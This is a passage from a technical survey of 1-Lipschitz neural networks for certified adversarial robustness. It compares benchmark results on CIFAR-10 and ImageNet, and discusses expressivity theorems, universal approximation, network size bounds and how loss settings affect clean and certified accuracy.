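| LipNeXt | 2026 | 64M | 81.5 | 71.2 | 45.9 | 53.3 | 41.3 |
| LipNeXt | 2026 | 256M | 85.0 | 73.2 | 43.3 | 57.4 | 44.1 |

In five years, CRA on CIFAR-10 rose by nearly 12 points and clean accuracy by more than 10. LipNeXt is also the newest construction in the October 2026 tutorial by Brau and colleagues. Hu and colleagues say that only AOL beats their network anywhere in the comparison, at the larger radius on CIFAR-10, but SLL is also ahead there in their own figures. SLL's lead may be larger than those figures show, since the literature survey in the *Technical Appendix* lists it at 51.3% at that radius. AOL and SLL have much lower clean accuracy, probably partly because of the loss function that Prach and Lampert introduced with AOL, which has a setting that trades clean accuracy for larger radii.

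The starting point is also uncertain. The appendix lists the original Cayley network with 2 million parameters, 75.3% clean accuracy and 59.1% CRA. The figures in the table probably come from a larger re-run, because the paper that introduced CPL retrained the Cayley and SOC networks for its own comparison.

Adding training images generated by a diffusion model raises the results further. With them, a LipNeXt network with 512 million parameters reaches 92.7% clean accuracy and 81.7% CRA on CIFAR-10. Without them, larger networks gained clean accuracy but lost CRA because they overfitted the 50,000 real images. The table shows this loss beginning at the larger radius, where the 256-million-parameter network has lower CRA than the 64-million-parameter one.

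The choice of layer made little difference when Lai and colleagues trained seven methods with the generated data, using networks of 59 to 83 million parameters. CRA on CIFAR-10 ranged from 76.4% for LOT to 78.3% for BRO. Cayley, last in the controlled comparison by Prach and colleagues, reached 77.7%, 16 points above its entry in the table. Most of the progress since 2021 therefore seems to come from better architectures, losses and data rather than better formulas for orthogonal matrices. LiResNet's penalty scored 78.1%, level with the exact constructions. A penalty can evidently do as well as a built-in limit if the network's bound is small and is used to compute the certificate, though the certificate then depends on power iteration having run long enough.

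### ImageNet and the effect of size

Certified networks long performed poorly on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. Hu and colleagues trained separate LipNeXt networks for perturbation budgets of 36/255 and 1. The second budget is about seven times the first and is common in work on randomised smoothing. Figures are percentages, and a dash marks a missing result.

| Network | Parameters | Generated data | Clean, trained for 36/255 | CRA at 36/255 | Clean, trained for 1 | CRA at 1 |
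|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51M | no | 45.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| LiResNet++ | 83M | yes | 49.0 | 38.3 | – | – |
| BRONet | 86M | no | 49.3 | 37.6 | – | – |
| BRONet | 86M | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1B | no | 55.9 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2B | no | 57.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

At ε = 1, LipNeXt gains 8 points, but the table compares it only with a network one-fortieth its size. At ε = 36/255, it leads BRONet by 3.6 points when neither uses generated data. With generated data, BRONet comes within half a point of LipNeXt without it, using less than a twentieth of the parameters. Generated data might also improve LipNeXt's results on ImageNet, but Hu and colleagues don't report a run that uses it.

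Hu, Leino and colleagues (2024) observed in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* that it was hard to add capacity to networks under a Lipschitz limit, and that the best of these networks tended to underfit their data. The LipNeXt experiments tested this on 400 of the ImageNet classes at ε = 1. Width is the number of channels.

| Held fixed | Layers | Width | Clean | CRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
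| 32 layers | 32 | 1,024 | 40.5 | 22.9 |
| 32 layers | 32 | 1,456 | 43.5 | 24.5 |
| 32 layers | 32 | 2,048 | 45.8 | 26.2 |
| 32 layers | 32 | 2,896 | 48.5 | 28.2 |
| 32 layers | 32 | 4,096 | 51.7 | 30.0 |
| Width 2,048 | 8 | 2,048 | 30.7 | 22.4 |
| Width 2,048 | 16 | 2,048 | 43.5 | 24.7 |
| Width 2,048 | 32 | 2,048 | 45.8 | 26.2 |
| Width 2,048 | 64 | 2,048 | 47.0 | 26.9 |
| Width 2,048 | 128 | 2,048 | 47.5 | 26.8 |
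| 1B parameters | 8 | 8,192 | 49.5 | 28.6 |
| 1B parameters | 16 | 5,792 | 50.4 | 29.2 |
| 1B parameters | 32 | 4,096 | 51.7 | 30.0 |
| 1B parameters | 64 | 2,896 | 51.2 | 29.6 |
| 1B parameters | 128 | 2,048 | 50.1 | 28.9 |

Each step in width roughly doubles the parameters and adds between 1.6 and 2.0 points of CRA, with no sign of levelling off up to a billion parameters. Extra depth helps little beyond 32 layers. Hu and colleagues conclude that 32 layers is the best depth for a billion parameters, but the evidence is weak. They report two different CRAs, 26.8% and 28.9%, for a network with 128 layers and a width of 2,048, and that gap is wider than the whole range among the five billion-parameter shapes. The trend with width is more secure, because CRA rises with every step across five networks, by seven points in total.

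## Which functions can a constrained network not represent?

A Lipschitz limit of 1 deliberately rules out functions that change faster than their input, such as 5x, or x² over a wide range. The robustness certificate depends on this restriction. A design can also unintentionally rule out functions that never change faster than their input, because the network cannot produce them without breaking the limits on its individual layers, and this further restriction does not improve robustness.

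A function must produce large enough margins without exceeding the allowed slope. The value of that limit matters little in itself, because rescaling the scores leaves the certified radii unchanged.

### Does robust classification need a steep function?

Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, prove that limiting a function's Lipschitz constant does not prevent it from classifying robustly, at least on the training data. If there are two classes, and any two training points from different classes lie more than c apart, then some function with a Lipschitz constant of 2/c has the correct sign everywhere within c/2 of each training point.

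The proof constructs the function. Let x⁺ be the training point of the positive class nearest to x, and x⁻ the nearest one of the negative class:

f(x) = 1 − (2/c) · ‖x − x⁺‖ if x is within c/2 of x⁺

f(x) = −1 + (2/c) · ‖x − x⁻‖ if x is within c/2 of x⁻

f(x) = 0 everywhere else

This puts an upright cone on every positive point and an inverted cone on every negative one. Each cone goes from height 1 or −1 to zero over a distance of c/2, so its slope is 2/c. Cones of opposite sign cannot overlap, because their centres are more than c apart. When the sign of one score decides the label, the certified radius is the size of the score divided by the Lipschitz constant, which at each of these points is 1 ÷ (2/c) = c/2. If two points of different classes are only slightly more than c apart, no classifier can guarantee a noticeably larger radius for both.

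In real datasets, images of different classes are usually far enough apart to allow large robust radii. Huster and colleagues measured the distance from each image to the nearest image of another class. In the 2-norm, it was at least 4.06 for 95% of MNIST images and at least 4.58 for 95% of CIFAR-10 images. Half the CIFAR-10 distance, 2.29, is about 16 times the usual certification budget of 36/255. In the maximum norm, the distances were 0.98 and 0.392 respectively, and half of each allows a radius of about 125 and 50 grey levels out of 255.

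A 1-Lipschitz limit therefore does not prevent a classifier from labelling nearly all its training images correctly and robustly. The theorem does not cover new images. The function in the proof is zero, and so gives no label, for any image further than c/2 from every training point, and Huster and colleagues expect it to generalise poorly. But the certificates of the networks of the time were about as weak on training images as on test images, so poor generalisation was not what held those networks back. Neither more capacity nor longer training helped much. Since a far better function existed for the training images, Huster and colleagues asked whether the networks could express it.

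### The absolute value and the maximum norm

Their test case is the absolute value |x|, whose slope is −1 to the left of zero and 1 to the right. It is 1-Lipschitz, and a ReLU network can compute it with two hidden units:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The network computes |x| with the column (1, −1) as its first layer and the row (1, 1) as its second. In the maximum norm, a matrix's Lipschitz constant is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row, which is 1 for the first layer and 2 for the second. In the 2-norm, it is √2 for each. The product is 2 in both norms, although the true constant of |x| is 1. To bring the product down to 1, the designer has to halve the output to |x|/2, which also halves every margin and the certified radius.

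Other ReLU networks also compute |x|, but in the maximum norm none of them does better. Huster and colleagues prove this with a measure of how much a function's slope varies along a line:

variability = total change in slope + |slope at the far left| + |slope at the far right|

| Function | Total change in slope | Slopes at the two ends | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| ReLU(x) | 1 | 0 and 1 | 2 |
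| \|x\|/2 | 1 | −½ and ½ | 2 |
| \|x\| | 2 | −1 and 1 | 4 |
| Zigzag with n corners and slopes of ±1 | 2n | ±1 and ±1 | 2n + 2 |

Their theorem concerns ReLU networks whose layer norms, measured in the maximum norm, multiply to at most k. Along any straight line through the input space, the variability of such a network's output is at most 2k. (The position on the line is measured so that one unit moves no pixel by more than 1.)

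The proof bounds the variability layer by layer. Along the line, each pixel is a linear function with a slope of at most 1, so its variability is at most 2. Each unit in the next layer takes a weighted sum of its inputs, and the variability of that sum is at most the largest variability among them times the sum of the absolute weights. One layer can therefore multiply the largest variability by at most the layer's norm.

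ReLU does not increase the variability. Suppose a function dips below zero, entering with slope −s and leaving with slope t. Its slope changes by at least s + t during the dip. ReLU flattens the dip, so the slope goes from −s to 0 to t, a total change of exactly s + t. If the function instead stays below zero all the way to one end of the line, the change to a slope of zero replaces the term for the slope at that end. Multiplying the layer norms together gives 2k.

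A ReLU network that outputs |x| therefore needs k ≥ 2, and one that outputs a zigzag with n corners needs k ≥ n + 1. A certificate based on the product of the norms is then n + 1 times smaller than one based on the zigzag's actual Lipschitz constant of 1. No finite k is enough for sin x over the whole number line, although sin x is also 1-Lipschitz.

Close approximations of |x| also fail. A function that stays very near |x| between −1 and 1 must have a slope close to −1 somewhere left of 0 and close to 1 somewhere right of 0, so its slope changes by at least nearly 2 between those points. Beyond each point, the change in slope and the final slope together add at least nearly 1 more. The variability is therefore at least nearly 4, whatever the function does outside the interval.

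The theorem limits what a network can express under a layer-by-layer bound. A tighter bound can allow the same architecture to represent more functions. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang developed one for networks with a single hidden layer, based on both weight matrices together and the worst combination of active and inactive units. In the network for |x|, the slope is 1 if only the first unit is active, −1 if only the second is, and 0 if both are. The largest absolute slope is 1, so the bound is exact for this network.

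Huster and colleagues closely reproduced that method's results on MNIST, where it gave stronger certificates than the layer-by-layer bound. They also found a line through the input space along which the learned function's variability exceeded 2k, so no ReLU network with a layer-by-layer bound of k could have represented it. But the method's own bound also becomes loose, because it counts combinations of active units that never occur. For example, the function ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1) is zero between −1 and 1 and has a slope of 1 outside that interval. Its two units are never active together, but the bound includes that case and is therefore 2.

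In a further MNIST experiment, Huster and colleagues penalised the product of the layer norms in a network with 500 hidden units. A moderate penalty increased the certified radii. A stronger penalty reduced clean accuracy and eventually stopped increasing the radii, on both training and test images. The radii remained far below what the cone construction shows to be possible. Adding layers helped slightly in the 2-norm, but in the maximum norm the deeper networks were hard to train. These results fit the theorem, but a training failure could also have produced them.

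### The 2-norm and the loss of gradient

Most networks with an exact limit use the 2-norm. Huster and colleagues say their theorem also applies to the 2-norm because a matrix's 2-norm is never larger than its maximum norm. That is false for some matrices, such as a column of two ones, which has a maximum norm of 1 and a 2-norm of √2. Even if the inequality held, it would not extend the theorem. Every network that met the maximum-norm limit would also meet the 2-norm limit, so the 2-norm would allow more functions, and a restriction proved for the smaller set need not apply to the larger one.

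For the 2-norm, *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* proves that a constrained network is linear if its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. The result applies to networks with one output and weight matrices whose spectral norms are at most 1. The activation must act on each unit separately, never decrease, and never have a slope above 1. ReLU, the sigmoid and most other common activations meet these conditions, some after rescaling.

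The proof starts from the last layer, a row of weights w of length at most 1. Passing the gradient back through the preceding activation multiplies each entry wᵢ by that unit's slope, which lies between 0 and 1. No earlier layer can lengthen the gradient, so its length must still be 1 after this step. This requires every unit with a non-zero weight to have slope 1 almost everywhere. Those units are then linear, so the last two layers merge into one linear layer. Repeating the argument reduces the whole network to a linear function.

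The absolute value is non-linear and has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so no network of this kind can represent it exactly. A ReLU unit passes the gradient back at full strength only while it is active, but it must sometimes be inactive to contribute anything non-linear, and part of the gradient is then lost. This loss comes from the ReLU, not from orthogonal weights. The same paper shows that if a 2-norm-constrained network has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, one can set all the singular values of its weight matrices to 1 without changing its output.

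The theorem excludes exact representation only, and a deep enough ReLU network can in fact come as close to |x| as one likes on a bounded interval. Take n layers of two units each, and let every layer rotate its input by 180°/n. Choose the offsets so that the first unit in each layer becomes active as x passes zero, while the second is always active. For positive x, both units pass on everything. For negative x, the first unit blocks a small part of the signal in each layer, which shortens it by a factor of cos(180°/n) and turns it slightly away from the signal for positive x. After n layers the two directions are opposite, and a final weight of −1 on the second unit gives, apart from a constant that the last offset removes,

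x for x > 0, and cosⁿ(180°/n) · |x| for x < 0

The factor is 0.61 for ten layers and 0.95 for a hundred. Even with ten layers, the layer norms multiply to 1 but the output's variability is at least 3.2, so the bound of 2k does not hold in the 2-norm. In its introduction, *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* cites Huster and colleagues as proving that norm-constrained ReLU networks cannot approximate the absolute value, but their theorem supports this only for the maximum norm. In the 2-norm, the practical problem is depth, because a single sharp bend at nearly full slope takes dozens of layers.

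A classifier does not need a gradient of length 1 everywhere, so the theorem does not show that ReLU harms real networks. The same paper includes a test of this on MNIST, using ReLU networks trained with orthonormal weights and a Lipschitz limit of 10. The largest singular value of the Jacobian at the training images was around 8, below the limit, while in networks with an activation that preserves the gradient it came close to 10.

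Tightening the limit also made the ReLU units active much more often. Without it, hardly any unit was active on more than 40% of the images. With it, in the worst case, about 10% of units were active on every image and so behaved linearly. The paper interprets this as a compromise between non-linearity and gradient length, and says that the effect on representational power is unclear.

### Two ways to fold a line

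The absolute value function folds the number line at zero, laying one half on top of the other. The fold preserves lengths on each side of zero, so it loses no gradient. ReLU instead maps every negative number to zero, which loses the gradient on that side. Two changes to the network's design make folding possible.

One is to sort. GroupSort, the activation that *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* proposes, divides a layer's units into groups and puts the values in each group in order. With groups of two it is MaxMin, the activation in Prach and colleagues' comparison of layers. To compute |x|, start with a column of length 1:

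x → (x, −x)/√2

Sorting with the larger value first gives (|x|, −|x|)/√2. The row (1, −1)/√2, which also has length 1, then recombines the two:

|x|/2 + |x|/2 = |x|

Every layer now has a 2-norm of 1, and the output has its full slope. Sorting changes only the order of the numbers, so it passes the gradient back with its length unchanged. The linearity theorem does not apply, because each output depends on two units rather than one. Sorting also lets the network represent |x| under the maximum-norm constraint. Sorting (x, −x) gives |x| as the larger value, and the weights (1, 0) select it, so both layers have a maximum norm of 1.

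Taking the absolute value of a unit directly also avoids the theorem, because that activation falls before it rises. Under the 2-norm limit, it can express exactly the same functions as MaxMin. A network can sort a pair (a, b) by rotating it by 45° to get (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, taking the absolute value of the second number, and rotating back to get the larger number and the smaller one. The absolute values in LipNeXt can therefore express everything that sorting pairs can.

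The other change keeps ReLU but places it inside a residual layer of the CPL type:

x − 2 · ReLU(x)

The residual layer x − 2ReLU(x) returns x for negative x and −x for positive x, so it computes −|x|, and a final weight of −1 gives |x|. Bounding the two terms separately gives a Lipschitz constant of 3, but the layer's slope is always 1 or −1. In higher dimensions, if w is a unit row vector, x − 2wᵀReLU(wx) leaves one half of space unchanged and reflects the other half onto it. If w = (−1, 1)/√2, the reflection swaps two numbers whenever the second is larger, so this residual layer is MaxMin.

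### Which designs can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function?

A classifier's function needs to bend in many places and in many directions. The strongest possible guarantee that a constrained design can represent such functions is universal approximation. This means that for every 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded region, and every tolerance, the design contains a 1-Lipschitz network that stays within that tolerance of the function throughout the region. The classical approximation theorems for neural networks do not guarantee this, because their constructions typically use layers with large Lipschitz constants.

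*Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* proves it with a version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a standard result on approximating continuous functions. Its restricted version says that a set of 1-Lipschitz functions is universal if it meets two conditions:

1. For any two functions in the set, their pointwise maximum and minimum are also in the set.
2. For any two points, and any two values that differ by no more than the distance between the points, some function in the set takes those values there.

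Let g be the target and ε the tolerance. Fix a point x. For each other point y, condition 2 gives a function that agrees with g at both x and y, and so stays below g + ε in some neighbourhood of y. Finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover the region, so the minimum of the corresponding functions is below g + ε everywhere. This minimum still equals g at x, so it is above g − ε in some neighbourhood of x. Finitely many points x have neighbourhoods of this kind that together cover the region, and the maximum of their minimums is within ε of g everywhere.

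GroupSort networks satisfy the second condition with a single linear layer. They satisfy the first by running two networks side by side, sorting the two outputs, and keeping the larger or the smaller. Both networks need the input, so the rows of their first matrices must be stacked. Stacking two rows of length 1 can give a matrix with a 2-norm of √2, but it does not increase the largest row sum. The theorem therefore limits each row of the first matrix to length 1, and each row of the later matrices to a sum of absolute weights of 1. A perturbation of 2-norm δ then changes each unit in the first layer by at most δ, and no later layer increases the largest change, so the single output is 1-Lipschitz in the 2-norm of the image.

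Designers usually train a different class of networks, which limit the 2-norm of every layer. The paper left open whether GroupSort networks with this limit are universal, though its experiments found no 1-Lipschitz function that they could not approximate.

Two later papers also leave the question open. *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (Tanielian, Sangnier and Biau, 2021) shows that networks with the same mixed limits as in the original theorem can exactly represent every 1-Lipschitz function made of finitely many linear pieces, because any such function is a maximum of minimums of its pieces.

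*Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb, 2025) studies residual networks with ReLU and proves two theorems about functions with a single output. The first shows that networks made of CPL-type residual layers, with any width and depth, are universal, but it does not limit the norm of the first layer. In the constructive proof, that layer computes all the linear pieces at once, and stacking many rows of length 1 can give it a large norm. The residual layers then find the maximums and minimums. The theorem requires the finished network to be 1-Lipschitz, but gives no rule for the individual layers that would ensure this.

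Existing networks of this type usually limit the first layer's norm to 1, and Murari and colleagues say their theory does not prove that such networks are universal. They suggest leaving that layer unconstrained and penalising steep gradients during training, but the network would then lose its built-in certificate.

Their second theorem restores the guarantee with a new architecture that needs only d + 3 units per layer for an input of d numbers, or 787 for an MNIST image. In the proof, d of those units carry a copy of the input through the network. The other three compute one linear piece at a time and keep a running minimum and maximum, so the depth grows with the number of pieces. Constrained linear maps between the residual layers produce each new piece from the stored copy. Some of these maps can stretch 2-norm distances on their own, but the limits on their rows keep the whole network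 1-Lipschitz.

In *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks*, Cohen, Huster and Cohen (2019) prove that, for the maximum norm, networks with only three layers of weights are universal if the activation sorts each whole layer. The first layer computes the linear pieces and adds a different large offset to each group of pieces, so that sorting the whole layer also sorts each group separately. The second layer picks the maximum of each group and removes the offsets. After another sort, the third layer picks the smallest of these maximums.

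One step of the published proof uses a slope that can be too steep in the maximum norm. This can be fixed by using only the coordinate in which the two points differ most. In experiments by Cohen and colleagues, networks with two layers of weights failed on a roof-shaped surface with three flat faces. These networks sort only once, then take a weighted sum with the same weights for every input. Cohen and colleagues treat the failure as evidence that two layers are not enough, but do not prove it.

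### Classifiers with more than two classes

Most of these theorems cover functions with a single output, but an image classifier produces a list of scores. The GroupSort theorem extends to lists when images and scores are both measured in the maximum norm, because taking the maximum or minimum of each score separately then keeps the function 1-Lipschitz. In the 2-norm, this step can break the limit. For example, (x, 0) and (0, x) are both 1-Lipschitz functions of x, but taking the larger value in each position gives (x, x) for positive x, and its length grows √2 times as fast as x.

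In 2019, Cohen and colleagues listed the 2-norm case for functions with several outputs as unresolved. Murari and colleagues proved in 2025 that residual networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function of this kind, but the approximating networks may have Lipschitz constants above 1, so the theorem provides no robustness certificate. Murari and colleagues leave enforcing the limit to future work.

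A designer can avoid the problem by training a separate 1-Lipschitz network for each class. The single-output theorems then apply to each network, so they cover classifiers with any number of classes. However, the certified radius is smaller for the same margin. A perturbation δ can lower the winning score by up to ‖δ‖₂ and raise a rival's by the same amount, so the radius is the margin divided by 2, compared with the margin divided by √2 for a single network whose whole vector of scores is 1-Lipschitz.

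Using one function per class does not reduce the certified radius in the cone construction. At a training point, the correct class scores 1 and every other class scores −1, so the margin is 2. Each function has a Lipschitz constant of 2/c, so the certified radius is 2 ÷ (2 · 2/c) = c/2, the same as with two classes.

### The size a network needs

Universality means that a suitable network exists, and it may be enormous. Tanielian and colleagues give upper bounds for GroupSort networks with groups of two. To approximate any 1-Lipschitz function of d ≥ 2 inputs between 0 and 1 within ε, it is enough to have

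depth of order d² · log₂(2√d/ε), and a number of units of order (2√d/ε)^(d²)

With ε = 0.1 and constant factors left out, the number of units is 640,000 for two inputs and about 70 trillion for three. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the number of units has about 1.7 million digits. Sorting larger groups makes the depth independent of ε but lowers the exponent only from d² to d² − 1.

These figures are upper bounds, and smaller networks may be enough. In a one-dimensional test, the target function had 32 linear pieces, for which the upper bound is 3,103 units. A network with about 1,000 units, in layers of 50, reproduced it almost perfectly. Tanielian and colleagues cite a bound with exponent d instead of d² for ReLU networks with no limit on their weights, although those networks need not be 1-Lipschitz.

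A network that can closely approximate any 1-Lipschitz function must grow exponentially with the number of inputs, d. Such a function can have either a bump or a dip of height ε in each of roughly (1/2ε)^d cells, and the network must be able to store all these choices. For MNIST, which has 784 inputs, and ε = 0.1, there are about 5^784 cells. The functions that separate real images are presumably far simpler, but the approximation theorems do not quantify how much simpler, so a designer cannot use them to decide how wide a network should be.

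### Whether training finds the function

To compare activations, *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* used a task with a known best answer. The network had to maximize its score, which was its output at one point minus its average output over a sphere of radius 1 around that point. The best 1-Lipschitz function is a cone with slope 1, which scores 1. The table gives the scores for inputs of 128 and 512 dimensions. Maxout keeps only the largest value in each group, and FullSort sorts the whole layer.

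| Activation | 128 dimensions, 3 layers | 128 dimensions, 7 layers | 512 dimensions, 3 layers | 512 dimensions, 7 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Maxout | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| MaxMin | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| FullSort | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

ReLU networks reach only about half the possible score, and more depth helps them little in high dimensions. MaxMin networks also score below the maximum. Enough MaxMin layers in series can sort a whole layer, so MaxMin networks of unlimited depth can express everything that FullSort networks can. Three or seven layers may be too few, or training may have missed a better solution; the results in the table are consistent with either explanation.

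Two other comparisons in the same paper do isolate the effect of training. In the first, FullSort can represent anything that MaxMin can at the same width and depth, because offsets can stop its sort from mixing the pairs. Yet on MNIST with orthonormalised weights, FullSort, which was perfect on cones, had a test error of 2.06%, compared with 1.25% for MaxMin and 1.54% for ReLU.

The second comparison is between spectral normalisation and orthonormal weights. Spectral normalisation divides a matrix by its largest singular value, which leaves an orthonormal matrix unchanged, so networks that use it can represent everything that networks with orthonormal weights can. In the paper, both kinds of network were trained to estimate a distance between real and generated MNIST digits. Apart from sampling error, a 1-Lipschitz function cannot overestimate this distance, so a higher estimate is better.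 With MaxMin, spectral normalisation reached 1.36 and orthonormal weights reached 2.16; with ReLU, the figures were 0.95 and 1.40. Spectral normalisation allows a larger set of functions but did worse both times because training rarely brought its other singular values up to 1.

Being able to reach the slope limit also helps when the data are noisy. Tanielian and colleagues trained networks on 100 samples of sin(15x)/15, which is 1-Lipschitz. Without noise, unconstrained ReLU networks fitted the function slightly better than GroupSort networks, but their Lipschitz constant exceeded 1. With noise, they overfitted, and their constant rose to nearly 2.7. Constrained ReLU networks did worse than GroupSort networks in both cases, and their constant was well below 1.

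Cohen and colleagues returned to the question that had led Huster, a co-author of both papers, to study the absolute value. On MNIST, penalised GroupSort networks gave much stronger certificates than ReLU networks in both norms. Removing the restriction on what the networks could express therefore helped, but the certificates still fell short of what the cone construction allows. In the maximum norm, networks with two layers of weights did best, although only those with three are known to be universal. The networks still showed no sign of overfitting the training images. Cohen and colleagues conclude that optimisation is the main remaining difficulty.

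## Why do constrained networks lose accuracy on ordinary images?

*LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) trained an ordinary 18-layer residual network to 93.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, while a similar network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 reached only 63.1%. Researchers disagree about the cause of such gaps. Some blame the training loss, which can reward wide margins at the expense of correct labels. Others think that constrained networks cannot fit their training images, that they have too few images to learn from, or that robustness and accuracy conflict in the task itself. These explanations are compatible, and many experiments bear on more than one.

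### The loss and the scale of the scores

A network with a Lipschitz limit of 1 can produce any labelling that an ordinary network can. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, point out that an ordinary network g has some finite Lipschitz constant L, so g/L is 1-Lipschitz. Both networks rank the classes in the same order, so they have the same accuracy and adversarial examples. In a plain ReLU network, one can also spread the division over the layers, by dividing each weight matrix by its norm and shrinking the offsets to match, so the labelling is still possible when every layer is limited.

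The division does change the log-loss (cross-entropy), because the loss depends on the size of the scores. Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network gives the correct class a score of 0.3 and each of the nine other classes a score of 0. The table shows the effect of multiplying all ten scores by the same number.

| Multiplier | Margin | Lipschitz constant | Probability of correct class | Log-loss | Certified radius |
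|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 13% | 2.04 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 3 | 10 | 69% | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 30 | 100 | nearly 100% | 8 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.21 |

The label and the certified radius stay the same, but the loss falls from 2.04 to almost nothing. The starting loss is close to 2.30, the loss from giving each of ten classes equal probability.

The multiplier also determines which images most influence training. The slope of the log-loss with respect to the correct class's score is p − 1, where p is the probability of that class. With a multiplier of 1, its size is 0.87 for the image above and 0.90 for an image that the network mislabels by the same margin. Training therefore puts almost as much weight on widening a margin that is already positive as on correcting an error. With a multiplier of 10, the sizes are 0.31 and 0.97 (leaving out the common factor of 10), so the mislabelled image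 has about three times as much influence as the correctly labelled one.

As the multiplier approaches zero, the loss comes to depend only on the average lead of the correct class, so a large lead on one image can outweigh an error on another. Suppose the inputs are points on a line. In the positive class, 51% of the points lie at 0 and 49% at 2. In the negative class, 49% lie at 1 and 51% at 3. A zigzag with slopes of ±1 can label every point correctly by giving positive points a score of 0.5 and negative points −0.5, for an average lead of 0.50. The straight line 2.5 − x has an average lead of 0.52, so it is better by this criterion even though it mislabels the points at 1, about a quarter of the data. Béthune and colleagues prove that the best function by this criterion can have an error rate arbitrarily close to 50% even if the classes do not overlap.

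Designers control this balance with two settings in the loss. Chiron and colleagues write it as the log-loss of the probabilities

softmax((z − ξ·y) / τ)

where z is the list of scores, y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and softmax converts scores into probabilities. Dividing by the temperature τ is the same as multiplying by 1/τ, so a temperature of 0.1 corresponds to the second row of the table. (Béthune and colleagues use "temperature" for the multiplier itself.) The offset ξ is a handicap on the correct class. In a 1-Lipschitz network, an offset of √2 · ε means that the correct class only draws level, as far as the loss is concerned, once the certified radius is ε. For the usual budget of 36/255, that offset is 0.20. Lipschitz-margin training imposes the same handicap by raising the wrong classes instead, since only differences between scores affect the probabilities.

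Béthune and colleagues argue that the default multiplier of 1 in common software partly explains the poor reputation of 1-Lipschitz networks. With a tuned loss, their small convolutional network reached 88.2% on CIFAR-10 without residual connections, batch normalisation or dropout. They also trained a 1-Lipschitz network with three layers of weights on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100 with random labels. It learned 99.9% of the labels with a multiplier of 256. With a different loss, which rewards margins directly, it learned 99.8% and certified 91% at a radius of 36/255. Because the labels were random, its accuracy on new images was only 1%. The experiment shows that a constrained network can fit very complicated boundaries, but not that it can learn boundaries that classify new images correctly.

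### What a larger constant buys

Chiron and colleagues treat the temperature as a change in the Lipschitz constant. A 1-Lipschitz network trained at temperature τ is equivalent to a network with constant 1/τ trained at temperature 1, provided that the offset changes in proportion. They trained networks with constants from 1 to 128 and no offset. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 in per cent, averaged over three runs. The attack is AutoAttack with a 2-norm budget of 0.5, larger than the certification budget of 36/255, or about 0.14.

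| Network | Clean | Under attack at 0.5 | CRA at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1 | 63.1 | 47.5 | 55.9 |
| Constant 4 | 78.2 | 51.8 | 62.1 |
| Constant 16 | 85.5 | 46.1 | 47.2 |
| Constant 32 | 86.7 | 41.9 | 30.8 |
| Constant 128 | 88.6 | 32.8 | 0.8 |
| Ordinary training | 93.0 | 0.3 | – |
| Adversarial training | 87.0 | 61.9 | – |

Raising the constant from 1 to 4 improves all three figures, so half of the 30-point gap in clean accuracy comes from a badly chosen scale that adds no robustness. Above 4, clean accuracy keeps rising but CRA falls, so there is a trade-off between the two among these networks.

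The scale has to be right during training, because rescaling a finished network corrects only its confidence. Chiron and colleagues found that a multiplier of about 1.85 was enough to calibrate a finished 1-Lipschitz network, so that its confidence matched its accuracy. Networks trained with different constants were best calibrated at a constant of about 32, and they had learned different functions.

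Their method, Lipschitz Scaling Training, uses calibration to choose the constant. After each pass through the data, it finds the temperature that would calibrate the network on held-out images and divides the constant by that temperature. This tightens the limit if the network is overconfident and loosens it if the network is underconfident. On CIFAR-10, the constant settled near 35 from starting values between 0.01 and 10. Clean accuracy was 86.6% and CRA 34.5%, although another table in the paper gives a CRA of 25.8% for the same constant. Adding an offset of 3 raised CRA to 63.1% and lowered clean accuracy to 76.9%. Calibration is a convenient way to pick a point on the trade-off, but Chiron and colleagues acknowledge that this point need not be the most robust one.

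Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, give the clearest evidence that the loss, and not the design of the layers, determines clean accuracy. They trained one 1-Lipschitz architecture with the log-loss of

softmax(s / (std(s) + t) − y)

where s is the list of scores, std(s) is its standard deviation and t is a setting. With t = 0, the loss stays the same if all the scores grow by a common factor, so a network gains nothing by producing larger scores. With t = 1/10, small scores remain small after the division and the loss is high, so training enlarges them. The first setting gave 93.2% clean accuracy and a CRA of 0.0%. The second gave 76.8% and 61.7%. An ordinary network in the same study had a clean accuracy of 94%.

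A network can therefore have hard limits on every layer and still reach nearly ordinary accuracy. But no value of t made the network good at both tasks, and the loss alone does not explain why.

### Underfitting

A network underfits if it does badly even on its training images. The usual remedy is a larger network, but making early constrained networks larger did not help. In *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) compared networks of different depths on CIFAR-100 and found that those built from BCOP, SOC or Cayley layers gained no certified accuracy from extra depth. Earlier papers had even found that residual networks, which normally make depth useful, did worse than plain convolutional networks on CIFAR-10.

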